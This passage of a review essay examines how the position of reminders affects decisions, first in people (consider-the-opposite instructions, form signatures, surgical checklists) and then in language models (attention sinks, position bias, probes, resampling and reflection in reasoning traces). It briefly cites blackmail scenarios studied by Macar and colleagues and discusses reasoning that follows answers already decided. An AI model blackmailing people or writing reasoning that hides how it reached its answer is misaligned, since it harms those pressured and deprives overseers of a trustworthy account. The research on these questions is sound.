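The best-known remedy is to consider the opposite. In the 1984 paper *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and the other that it did not. Without special instructions, people on each side rated the study that agreed with them as better research and became more extreme in their views. Telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not help. The bias disappeared in another group, who were told to ask at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if its results had pointed in the other direction.

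One possible explanation, from query theory, is that an instruction to be fair adds no new query, while imagining the opposite result makes people search for flaws they would otherwise have missed. So the content of a reminder can matter, and a general call for care may do little. But in the study that gave moral dilemmas to philosophers, asking people to consider both sides did not reduce the order effect, so even specific reminders may not always help. Lord and his co-authors gave their instruction before people read the studies and told them to apply it throughout. They did not test whether asking the question once, at the end, would have worked as well.

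### Signing a form at the top or the bottom

Honesty statements on forms provide the most direct test in people of whether a reminder works better at the start or the end. In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues claimed in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* that people report more honestly if they sign such a statement before filling in a form. They reasoned that a signature at the bottom comes too late, because the person has already written down any lies.

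In one laboratory experiment, participants earned money for puzzles they said they had solved. Of those who signed the reporting form at the top, 37 per cent overstated their results, compared with 79 per cent of those who signed at the bottom. The same paper reported a field experiment with an insurance company's customers, who had an incentive to understate how far they drove. Those who signed at the top reported about 2,400 more miles than those who signed at the bottom. Government agencies adopted the practice of having people sign at the top.

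The original researchers then retested the claim with two other researchers. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that varied the original method, with 4,559 people in total, and a 1,235-person direct replication of a laboratory experiment. None found a benefit from signing first.

In 2021 the blog *Data Colada* published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. Two years later the blog also reported signs of tampering in the data from the puzzle experiment. The original results therefore should not count as evidence, which leaves only the failed replications.

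Those replications tested placement by moving the same statement from one end of a task to the other, and they found no advantage for the start. They do not show that position never matters, since moving a reminder can change its effect only if it has one, and a routine signature may have very little effect. People can also go back and correct a form after reading the statement at the bottom.

In *A query theory account of a discrete choice experiment under oath*, Kemper, Popp and Nayga (2020) studied an honesty oath taken before a survey about hypothetical purchases. People often overstate what they would pay in such surveys. The oath changed both the content and the order of people's thoughts as they chose. This suggests that an ethical reminder at the start can steer later thoughts, but the study compared an oath with no oath, so it can't show that the start is the best place for the reminder.

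### Checklists with pauses before irreversible steps

Checklists place reminders at the points where a mistake would become hard to undo. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist requires the team to stop three times. Before giving the anaesthetic, they check the patient's identity, the procedure and known risks such as allergies. Just before the first incision, they confirm the patient, site and procedure again, and discuss what might go wrong. Before the patient leaves the operating room, they count the instruments and sponges and review the plan for recovery.

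The first large study, *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009), compared results before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. The study had no comparison group of hospitals that carried on as before, so it is hard to rule out that other improvements over the same period contributed to these declines.

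*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reported almost no change in a similar comparison across 101 hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither difference was statistically significant. The hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation, but a completed form does not prove that the team stopped to think. Ontario's low death rate also left less room for improvement.

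*Effect of the World Health Organization checklist on patient outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a study with a stronger design, carried out in two Norwegian hospitals. The researchers randomised the order in which surgical specialties began using the checklist, so that some could serve as a comparison for others. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent, but the fall in deaths was too small to distinguish from chance.

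The results suggest that a checklist can prevent harm but that introducing one does not guarantee it. They are much weaker evidence about timing, because each study compared the whole checklist with no checklist. The benefit could come from the particular items, better communication within the team or the pauses. Checking just before an incision makes practical sense because the patient is present, the plan is complete and the team can still stop. None of the three studies tested whether that moment is better than an earlier one, which would require giving the same checks to different teams at different times.

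## Why position matters inside a language model

Many order effects in people arise because they forget, tire and reinterpret what they hear. In a language model, an earlier sentence can affect a later one only through the calculation that produces each new token. Position affects that calculation in several places, some of which favour early text and others recent text.

### Attention as a fixed budget

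Most large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and revises that vector in a series of layers. Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, give a formula for what a head does, which in simplified notation is:

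αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

- sᵢⱼ is a score for how relevant token j is to token i. The head computes it by comparing a vector from token i (the query) with one from token j (the key).
- αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, the share of token i's attention that goes to token j.
- vⱼ is the value vector, the information that token j supplies.

The layer then adds the output to the vector that token i already had, a step known as a residual connection.

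The weights are all positive and add up to 1, so more attention for one token means less for the others. Suppose a trace contains a 10-token safety reminder and every token has the same score. When the context (everything the model has read and written so far) is 200 tokens long, the reminder gets 10/200 of the attention, or 5 per cent. At 10,000 tokens it gets 0.1 per cent. To get back to 5 per cent, its scores would have to exceed the others by some amount x:

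10eˣ / (10eˣ + 9,990) = 0.05

This gives eˣ ≈ 52.6, so x is about 4. Real scores are far from equal, and a head can focus sharply on a few relevant tokens. But the difference between scores is limited, and Barbero and colleagues cite a proof that attention can't stay sharply focused once the context is long enough.

Both sums in the formula include only tokens up to and including token i. This restriction, called the causal mask, lets a token draw on earlier tokens but never on later ones. If a model lists some cleaning products and then writes "Could this do harm?", the question can change how later tokens use the vectors already computed for the list, but not the vectors themselves. Asch's students could revise what they took "impulsive" to mean as they heard more words, but a model has to make any such revision in the tokens it writes next.

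Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula depends on order, so most designs add a position encoding. One method, ALiBi, subtracts m × (i − j) from each score, where i − j is the distance between the tokens and m sets how fast attention fades with distance. With m = 0.004, a reminder 1,000 tokens back loses 4 points, the same amount that the reminder in the example needed to gain. A more common method, rotary position encoding (RoPE), rotates the query and key by angles that depend on their positions, so the score reflects the distance between the two tokens. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that RoPE can also favour nearby tokens, though much more gently than ALiBi.

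Some recent designs leave out position encoding. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 replaces attention in 69 of its 93 layers with a fixed-size memory that fades over time. The fading itself carries information about order.

### Attention sinks, and what attention weight does not prove

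A head has to distribute all of its attention even when nothing in the context is relevant. It usually puts the surplus on the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Rizwan and colleagues cite measurements of a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7 per cent of all attention, and 83 per cent in one layer. Barbero and colleagues found that about 80 per cent of the heads in the much larger Llama 3.1 405B formed strong sinks.

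The causal mask helps explain why the first token plays this role. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to it, while it can't receive information from them. That makes it a stable place for a head to put attention it doesn't need.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they stop information from mixing too much as it passes through many layers. They changed a single word in the input to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread. It altered the other tokens' vectors much more when they removed the start marker. They also examined a head that focuses sharply on the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and on the start marker otherwise. The start marker had the smallest value vector, so the head did almost nothing when it attended there.

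A large attention weight doesn't prove a large influence, because a token contributes its weight multiplied by its value vector. In five open models, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the attention sink's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times smaller than normal. If a sink gets 80 per cent of the attention and its vector is a tenth of the normal size, it contributes 0.08 units. Ordinary tokens that share the other 20 per cent contribute a total of 0.20 if their vectors point in the same direction.

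A consideration with a small attention weight can still influence the answer. A safety reminder, for example, might shape the sentence after it, which then shapes the answer, even if the answer's tokens give the reminder almost no attention. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews two studies from 2019 that made researchers wary of reading weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. Serrano and Smith found that removing tokens with high weights often changed little, while removing some with low weights caused severe failures. But *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that those studies mostly tested models that classify text rather than write it.

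Attention weights still contain useful information. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that learns how much to rely on the weights. It predicted the effect of removing pieces of text about as well as a method that actually removed them, with far less computation. But the paper calls attention an imperfect proxy, partly because it misses interactions between tokens. Resampling is a safer way to find out whether a reminder affected a decision.

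### Lost in the middle, then and now

In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues reported that language models often failed to use information in the middle of a long prompt. They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Accuracy was highest when that document came near the beginning or the end. The effect became known as "lost in the middle", after the paper's title. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) puts the drop in the middle at more than 30 per cent and lists GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 among the models affected.

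Those models are long obsolete, and some newer ones no longer show the effect under similar conditions. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem either in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other text or at the end, just before the model's response. The table shows the results at the longest length when the other text was similar problems with worked solutions. Each figure is accuracy with the problem in the middle minus accuracy with it at the end, in percentage points.

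| Developer | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0 (V3.2) | −4 (V4-Pro) |
| Moonshot | −6 (Kimi k2.5) | +2 (Kimi-K2.6) |
| Zhipu | −34 (GLM-4.7-FlashX) | +2 (GLM-5.1) |
| Xiaomi | −88 (MiMo-v2-Flash) | −32 (MiMo-V2.5-Pro) |

Each condition had only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. The improvement also depended on the surrounding text. When Zhang and colleagues surrounded the problem with similar problems that had no solutions, all four newer models did worse when the problem was in the middle, by 16 to 56 points depending on the model and length. Unrelated prose had almost no effect on most of the five earlier models they tested with it.

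Part of the difficulty may be identifying which problem to solve. In the earlier models, 76 per cent of the wrong answers to problems in the middle were correct answers to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22 per cent for problems at the end. Adding a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token prompt brought all nine models within 4 points of their accuracy with a single copy at the end. Putting both copies in the middle helped less reliably. Kimi k2.5's accuracy rose from 40 to 92 per cent, but an older Qwen model's stayed at 4 per cent.

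The study did not test the beginning of the prompt, so it can't show whether the full U-shaped curve still appears in these models. It also included no models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The shape of the curve also depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a test of long documents in several languages, accuracy was highest near the edges when models had to supply a missing word or paragraph. When they had to supply a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle, apparently because they relied on superficial cues such as overlapping words.

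### Where the bias comes from

One explanation is that the causal mask can favour early text even if every token gets equal attention. Suppose, for example, that there are three tokens, and each layer replaces each token's vector with the average of that vector and all earlier ones. The table shows how much of the third token's vector comes from each original token.

| Calculation | First token | Second token | Third token |
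|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two layers | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the old vector | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The first token gains influence in the second layer because the first layer has already mixed it into the others. It makes up half of the second token and a third of the third token, so the second layer raises its share of the third token to 1/3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 61 per cent. The last row adds a residual connection, which preserves part of each token's own vector. This favours the most recent token and leaves the middle token with the least influence.

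Wu and colleagues proved a general version of the second row. In a simplified transformer with no residual connections, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100 per cent as the number of layers grows. A position encoding that favours nearby text counteracts this. With ALiBi, the most influential token after t layers lies about t/(eᵐ − 1) tokens back, where m is the strength of the penalty on distance. For t = 24 and m = 0.1, that is about 228 tokens. Doubling the number of layers doubles the distance, while a larger m shortens it.

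Real models do not collapse onto the first token in this way. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to residual connections. It estimates how much each layer of a trained model relies on its residual connection and uses this to predict how much each position influences the output. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average error was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory without residual connections. Many of the predicted curves were U-shaped, with more influence at the beginning and end than in the middle.

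*The Cognitive Divergence* attributes the weak middle to RoPE, but Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found the same U shape in untrained models with and without RoPE. Training a 24-layer Qwen2 model left the overall shape in place. However, Chowdhury measured how strongly the output responded to small changes at each position, not whether a model can find and use a fact there. A model can learn to compensate for an initial weakness in the middle, and the recent results on long prompts suggest that some have.

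Training can also create a position bias. When Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find a matching item in a list, a U-shaped accuracy curve appeared only if the answers in the training data were always at the beginning or the end. When the answers were spread evenly, deeper networks favoured earlier items.

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), whose paper *Lost in the Middle* shares its main title with the 2023 one, propose that the curve arises because some training text requires a model to recall something from far back, while some requires only the last few words. They trained small GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list, in any order, tended to start from the beginning. Models that had to recall only the last one to seven items did best on the most recent ones. When the researchers combined the tasks, the GPT-2 models produced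 a U-shaped curve. The larger Llama model recalled almost everything, but it began its answers from either end of the list.

The whole-list task gave every position equal importance, so it doesn't explain why models favoured the beginning. Salvatore and colleagues therefore gave the same task to two other kinds of network. An autoregressive recurrent network, which processes a sequence in order using only what came before, showed strong primacy. The encoder-decoder T5, whose encoder lets each item draw on later items as well as earlier ones, recalled all positions about equally well and was about as likely to start from any of them. This supports the idea that primacy comes from processing text in one direction, although the two networks also differ in other ways.

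Attention sinks may also contribute to position bias. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the primacy effect in Salvatore's models but barely affected recall of the last few items. The intervention was crude, because it disturbed whole layers and often reduced recall across the entire list. Rizwan and colleagues found that sink strength and position bias varied independently in four very small models, so some newer designs that remove sinks may still have position bias.

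A language model can produce a U-shaped curve without attention. Mamba is a language model design that carries a running memory forward and updates it with each token. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter version lists of facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and then asked it to complete one of them. It did best on facts near the beginning and end of the list.

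The researchers found different causes for the two ends of the curve. Some parts of Mamba's memory faded very slowly and preserved the earliest facts. Blocking those parts sharply reduced recall of the first fact, while blocking the same number of random parts did not. Recent facts had an advantage because they had faded fewer times, and inserting random words before the question weakened that advantage. The dip in the middle was deeper when every fact used the same verb, which again suggests that similar material makes the middle harder to use.

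However, processing text in order does not always produce primacy. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) tested networks on whether particular numbers had appeared in a list. S4, a forerunner of Mamba, was most accurate for the first numbers, while an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, was about equally accurate for all positions. A model's bias therefore seems to depend on its design, its training and the task.

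### When models judge what they read

Position can affect a model's judgment even when the model has no trouble finding and using all the material. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, adapted Asch's experiment on trait words, in which people gave more weight to the traits that came first. He made 200 pairs of job candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same six traits, but one description began with the three good traits and the other with the three bad ones. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are all now several generations old.

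When the models had to choose between the two candidates, GPT-4o picked the one whose good traits were listed first in 65.5 per cent of pairs and the other in 31 per cent. Gemini chose each equally often. Claude refused to choose every time, and pointed out that the descriptions contained the same traits.

Hämäläinen then had the models rate each candidate separately, from 1 to 5.

| Higher rating | GPT-4o | Gemini | Claude |
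|---|---|---|---|
| Good traits first | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Bad traits first | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| No difference | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

GPT-4o and Claude usually gave both candidates the same rating. When any model rated them differently, it mostly favoured the candidate whose good traits came last, a recency effect. GPT-4o therefore showed primacy in one version of the task and recency in the other, with the same descriptions. Hämäläinen told the models to reply with only a choice or a number, so the results provide little evidence about judgments that follow a reasoning trace.

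In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) tested a small current model, Gemma 4-e4b, with pairs of short documents that disagreed. One document might recommend "Agile" and the other "Waterfall", two ways of managing a project, and the model had to say which to use. Fitch ran each of 13 word pairs in four versions, swapping the order of the documents and which word each one recommended. Averaging over the four versions cancelled out any preference for a particular word.

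She measured the effect in nats, a unit of log odds. A shift of one nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. The model favoured the word in the first document in all ten conditions, which differed in how the documents were labelled and worded. The effect ranged from 0.172 to 0.884 nats. If the choice were otherwise even, the model would choose the first document's word between 54 and 71 per cent of the time.

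These figures measure the shift from a neutral midpoint, so moving a document from second place to first has twice the effect, between 0.34 and 1.77 nats. Igoe and colleagues found a first-place advantage of 0.69 decibans, or about 0.16 nats, in Qwen3. The tasks were very different, but a preference for the first item can be much larger than the one they found.

The effect of order was strongest when the documents had neutral labels and identical wording apart from the recommended word. It was weakest when one document was an official guideline, the other was a team update, and their wording differed. When both the label and the text identified one document as the official guideline and the other as the recent update, that difference shifted the answer towards the update by 1.054 nats, while order shifted it by 0.265. Order may matter less when two documents differ in a way that seems relevant.

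### From reading a prompt to writing a trace

These curves don't show where a safety thought should go in a reasoning trace. Moving text within a fixed prompt can show how much it counts at each position, but this leaves out most of the steering that happens when the model writes the text itself.

A reasoning trace also starts partway through the context, after the user's request and usually some instructions from the developer. If the prompt and the trace are each 5,000 tokens long, a safety thought at the start of the trace is in the middle of the context once the trace is complete. Wu and colleagues' theory gives the greatest advantage to the first token in the context, which can never be part of the trace. However, Chowdhury found that a trained model responded strongly to text at the boundaries between documents. The start of a trace is also a boundary, so its first words might have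 some advantage, but that experiment did not include reasoning traces.

A fact in a prompt stays the same distance from the point where the answer begins, but a thought in a reasoning trace falls further behind with every new token. The model can make up for this by repeating the thought or drawing a conclusion from it, which puts it back among the most recent tokens. An early thought may therefore keep its influence even if later tokens give the original sentence very little attention.

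Most of the tests also measure whether a model can find information, but a safety thought has to affect a decision. A model could repeat "Could this do harm?" exactly and still answer the question badly. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenarios, the model wrote the sentence itself, which may also matter. Measuring the effect of placement therefore requires changing the reasoning trace and letting the model write the rest.

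## Early steps and later corrections in mathematical and factual reasoning

Researchers can check a model's answers to mathematical and factual questions, so they can tell whether a later step corrected an error or introduced one. This makes such questions useful for studying how much the early steps of a reasoning trace determine the outcome. Many of the same methods apply to safety decisions, though these often have no agreed right answer.

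### Three ways to find when an answer is fixed

Forced answering cuts a trace at a chosen point and makes the model answer immediately, for example by adding "Therefore, the final answer is". Resampling also cuts the trace, but lets the model finish its reasoning before it answers. Probing leaves the trace intact and trains a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the final answer from the model's activations, the vectors it computes for each token. Resampling and probing work for any outcome that researchers can label, and *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) applies both to refusal.

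Resampling gives the most direct measure of a sentence's effect on the answer. If 8 of 10 continuations reach answer A when they start just before a sentence, but only 3 of 10 do when they start just after it, the estimated effect is a drop of 50 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the samples are small. If the sentence made no difference, a gap at least this large would still arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples.

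Suppose also that four of the ten earlier continuations open with the same thought in other words. Two of those four reach A, as do all six of the others. The rate without the thought is then 6 out of 6, and the estimated drop grows to 70 points. *Thought Anchors* makes this correction by leaving out continuations whose next sentence is too close in meaning to the original. With 100 continuations per sentence and an average of 144 sentences per trace, this method can require about 14,400 continuations for one trace, whereas a trained probe takes very little computation to run.

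Forced answering tests what a model can answer with the work done so far, while resampling estimates which answer the trace is likely to reach, so the two can disagree about the same sentence. In one example from *Thought Anchors*, a model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 and its leading zero doesn't count. The share of resampled continuations that reached the correct answer fell between sentences 6 and 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model started a conversion to decimal. Forced answering missed this rise, since at that point the model had a plan but no result.

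### Why a decodable answer may still change

Probes can often predict a model's answer before the model has written any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested this on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, which follow instructions and can reason step by step but were not trained as reasoning models. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement about history contained an anachronism.

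The probe was simple:

w = (average activations before a "yes" answer) − (average activations before a "no" answer)

Both averages came from the last token before the reasoning began. The probe then scored each new question by how closely its activations pointed in the direction w. The researchers measured success by AUC, the probability that a random "yes" case scores higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For anachronisms, the AUC was above 0.98 in all five models.

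A probe's success shows that the activations correlate with the eventual answer, but not that the models had already decided. The probe may be detecting features of questions that usually lead to "yes", even if the model reaches that answer through its reasoning. To find out whether an answer is already decided, researchers have to change the later steps and see whether the answer changes too.

Cox and colleagues altered the models' reasoning in two ways, using questions that the models had answered correctly. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, no more than 20 per cent of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually didn't need their own reasoning to reach the same answer. But when they supplied reasoning with a mistake that implied the opposite answer, more than half of the anachronism answers changed in every model. Later text could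 therefore overturn answers that were almost perfectly decodable at the start.

The researchers also added the direction w to the activations while the models wrote. This changed answers more often than adding an equally large vector in a random direction. In one case, the model supported its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The direction the probe found can therefore influence the answer. However, the researchers added the vector at every token, including those of the answer itself, so it may have acted on the answer directly rather than through an early decision. In the one reasoning model they tested, a probe predicted answers with some success, but adding the vector rarely changed them.

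### Easy and hard questions

The probes did much worse on logical deduction, with AUCs between 0.69 and 0.88. Reasoning also helped most on this task. Writing out its reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent, but only from 87.4 to 87.8 per cent on anachronisms. When a model has to work out an answer, a probe can detect less of it beforehand.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar pattern in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At each point in a trace, they compared a probe, forced answering, and a monitor. The monitor was another language model that read the trace so far and identified which answer, if any,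 the trace had reached.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at more similar rates. The table shows the average difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement. A value near 0 means that the written reasoning revealed the final answer at about the same rate as the probe detected it.

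| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is very large in DeepSeek-R1 and smaller in GPT-OSS, where a sizeable gap remained even on the hard questions.

Stopping a trace early tests whether the rest of it was needed. On MMLU-Redux, Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once a probe was 95 per cent confident in its prediction of the answer, and they used that prediction as the answer. This kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy and used 68 per cent fewer tokens, so the later reasoning added little for most of these questions.

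Difficulty also depends on the model. In smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the probe was less accurate at the beginning of MMLU-Redux traces. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. More questions are easy for stronger models, so more of their answers may be decodable at the start.

A later step can reverse even a confident reading. DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. It first treated the code as Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the corresponding answer rose to 90 per cent. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the two versions and corrected itself, and the probe's prediction changed as well.

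### Errors in the first step

Early research on order in model reasoning focused on the prompt. In 2024, Xinyun Chen and colleagues reported in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* that shuffling the premises of a logic problem could reduce accuracy by more than 30 per cent. The models of the time did best when the premises came in the order the proof used them. Reasoning models should be less affected, because they can restate the premises in a more useful order before drawing conclusions. Igoe and colleagues found only small order effects in models from 2026, but they tested experimental evidence, not the premises of a proof.

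A reasoning model's own first step may matter more. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied two small reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B. They generated 64 traces for each of 60 competition maths problems and excluded the problems that a model always or never solved. They defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", a word that often marks a change of approach, and had the model answer from that step alone. The paper reports a 40 per cent drop in final accuracy when this early answer was wrong.

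This is a correlation, and a hard problem could cause errors both in the first step and later. The drop persisted when the researchers compared problems of similar difficulty, although they used only three broad difficulty groups.

They also altered the first step themselves. They took the conclusion of a correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the final answer, and put the rest at the start of a new trace. In a second version, they changed the correct number by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. Accuracy fell from 94.8 to 28.5 per cent in the DeepSeek model and from 71.4 to 37.0 per cent in Qwen3-8B. But this "first step" summarised a complete solution, so it gave much stronger evidence for an answer than the opening of an ordinary trace does.

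More natural errors did less damage. The researchers built a benchmark called LaBoR from 53 problems, each with a flawed first step written by the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They kept only steps from which neither that model nor a related 14-billion-parameter model had recovered. Most of the eight open models they tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower than when they started afresh, or about two to six problems. Qwen3-235B-A22B's score did not drop, even though it solved only 47.2 per cent of the problems. This suggests a stronger model can recover from a bad start, but the evidence is from only one model on a small test.

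The opening of a reasoning trace can also help identify which traces are worth continuing. Liao and colleagues generated 64 openings of 512 tokens for each problem, scored them with a separate model, and continued only the 16 highest-scoring ones. A majority vote among those 16 was about as accurate as a vote among all 64 full traces and used less than 30 per cent of the tokens.

### Sentences that change the outcome

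The most influential sentences can come later in a chain of reasoning. *Thought Anchors* examined 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten maths problems. It sorted the sentences by function and used resampling to measure their effects. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back to an earlier point, tended to change the final answer most. Calculations made up about a third of all sentences but had less effect.

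Forced answering gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. A calculation changes what the model can answer immediately, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost certain to appear. The same difference appeared at sentence 13 of the binary problem, where the plan to convert the number came well before the result.

In the rest of that trace, the model reached 19 by sentence 41 and then identified the conflict with its earlier answer of 20. It checked both parts of the new calculation, but did not explain the original mistake until sentence 66. The early error still affected what the model wrote, even though it no longer determined the answer.

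The researchers chose problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. If it had solved a problem 99 per cent of the time, few sentences could have made much difference to the outcome. The results therefore describe reasoning traces that could easily have ended in either a right or a wrong answer, and they come mainly from one small model.

Many steps seem to have almost no effect. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, scored individual steps by slightly changing the numbers in them and forcing an answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well:

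score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

Each change is the difference in the model's confidence in its original final answer. Suppose that altering a step lowers this confidence from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.10 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.40) = 0.21. Testing the step without the earlier steps intact matters because a step can appear useless when earlier steps already contain the same information.

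On a standard set of maths problems, about 35 per cent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, and nearly 60 per cent of those written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. Some of these steps looked like checks of earlier work. Later steps scored higher on average, which seems to conflict with the importance of the first step. But the method probably favours calculations near the end and understates the effect of an early plan, because it relies on forced answers and changes to numbers.

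### Reflection after the first answer

A reasoning model often continues reasoning after it has reached an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied how often this changes the result. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight open reasoning models, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of maths problems. They used another language model to find every line that contained a possible final answer. Human checkers judged 94 per cent of a sample of these extractions correct.

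The researchers called the text between one such answer and the next a reflection. More than 90 per cent of reflections ended with the same answer as before, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

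The rate of correction looks low partly because models check the same answer repeatedly. If 100 traces contain four reflections each, and three of the 400 reflections fix a wrong answer, fewer than 1 per cent of reflections are corrections, but accuracy rises by 3 points. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7 to 80.9 per cent, and its accuracy on the difficult AIME 2025 problems fell from 70.8 to 65.0 per cent.

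Training did not make the models much better at correcting themselves. The researchers trained two models on reasoning traces cut off at different points, from just after the first answer to just after the sixth. Training on the longest traces instead of the shortest raised the accuracy of the first answer by an average of 3.75 points, but increased the gain from later reflection by only 0.3 points. In another experiment, including more examples in which reflection fixed a mistake did not make the models more likely to fix their own mistakes.

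"First try" here means all the reasoning up to the first answer, including any backtracking. On harder problems, that answer appeared later in the trace. This makes the results compatible with *Thought Anchors*. A model can change direction while it is still working towards an answer, but it rarely does so once it has written one down. If safety decisions work the same way, a model that checks for harm only after drafting its response will usually approve the draft.

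### What "wait" signals

Reasoning models often write "wait" when they appear to reconsider, but the word is more common in traces that end in a wrong answer. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured how likely DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was to begin a new paragraph with it. The average probability was 25.75 per cent in incorrect traces and 15.40 per cent in correct ones. Many people had taken such moments as evidence of sudden insight after DeepSeek's researchers drew attention to them in an early version of R1.

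This does not show that writing "wait" causes mistakes, because a model may write it more often on problems that are difficult for it. Uncertainty seems to play a part. Boppana and colleagues identified 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces in which the probe was at least 90 per cent confident throughout. These contained about 2 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or reversals per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the other traces. Their abstract states that such moments occur "almost exclusively" when the probe shows large changes in belief, which is too strong for a twofold difference. The written reconsideration tended to follow a change in the probe's prediction in some cases and to precede it in others.

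The effect of the word "wait" depends partly on when it appears. Hwang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct answer often jumped instead of rising gradually. When "wait" came before the jump, the model usually revised or extended its reasoning. When it came afterwards, the model was mostly rechecking an answer it already had. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives an example from a small Qwen model that wrote "Wait" 17 times in one trace. The second brought the model closer to the correct reading of the problem, while the twelfth reopened a settled point and led to about 700 wasted tokens.

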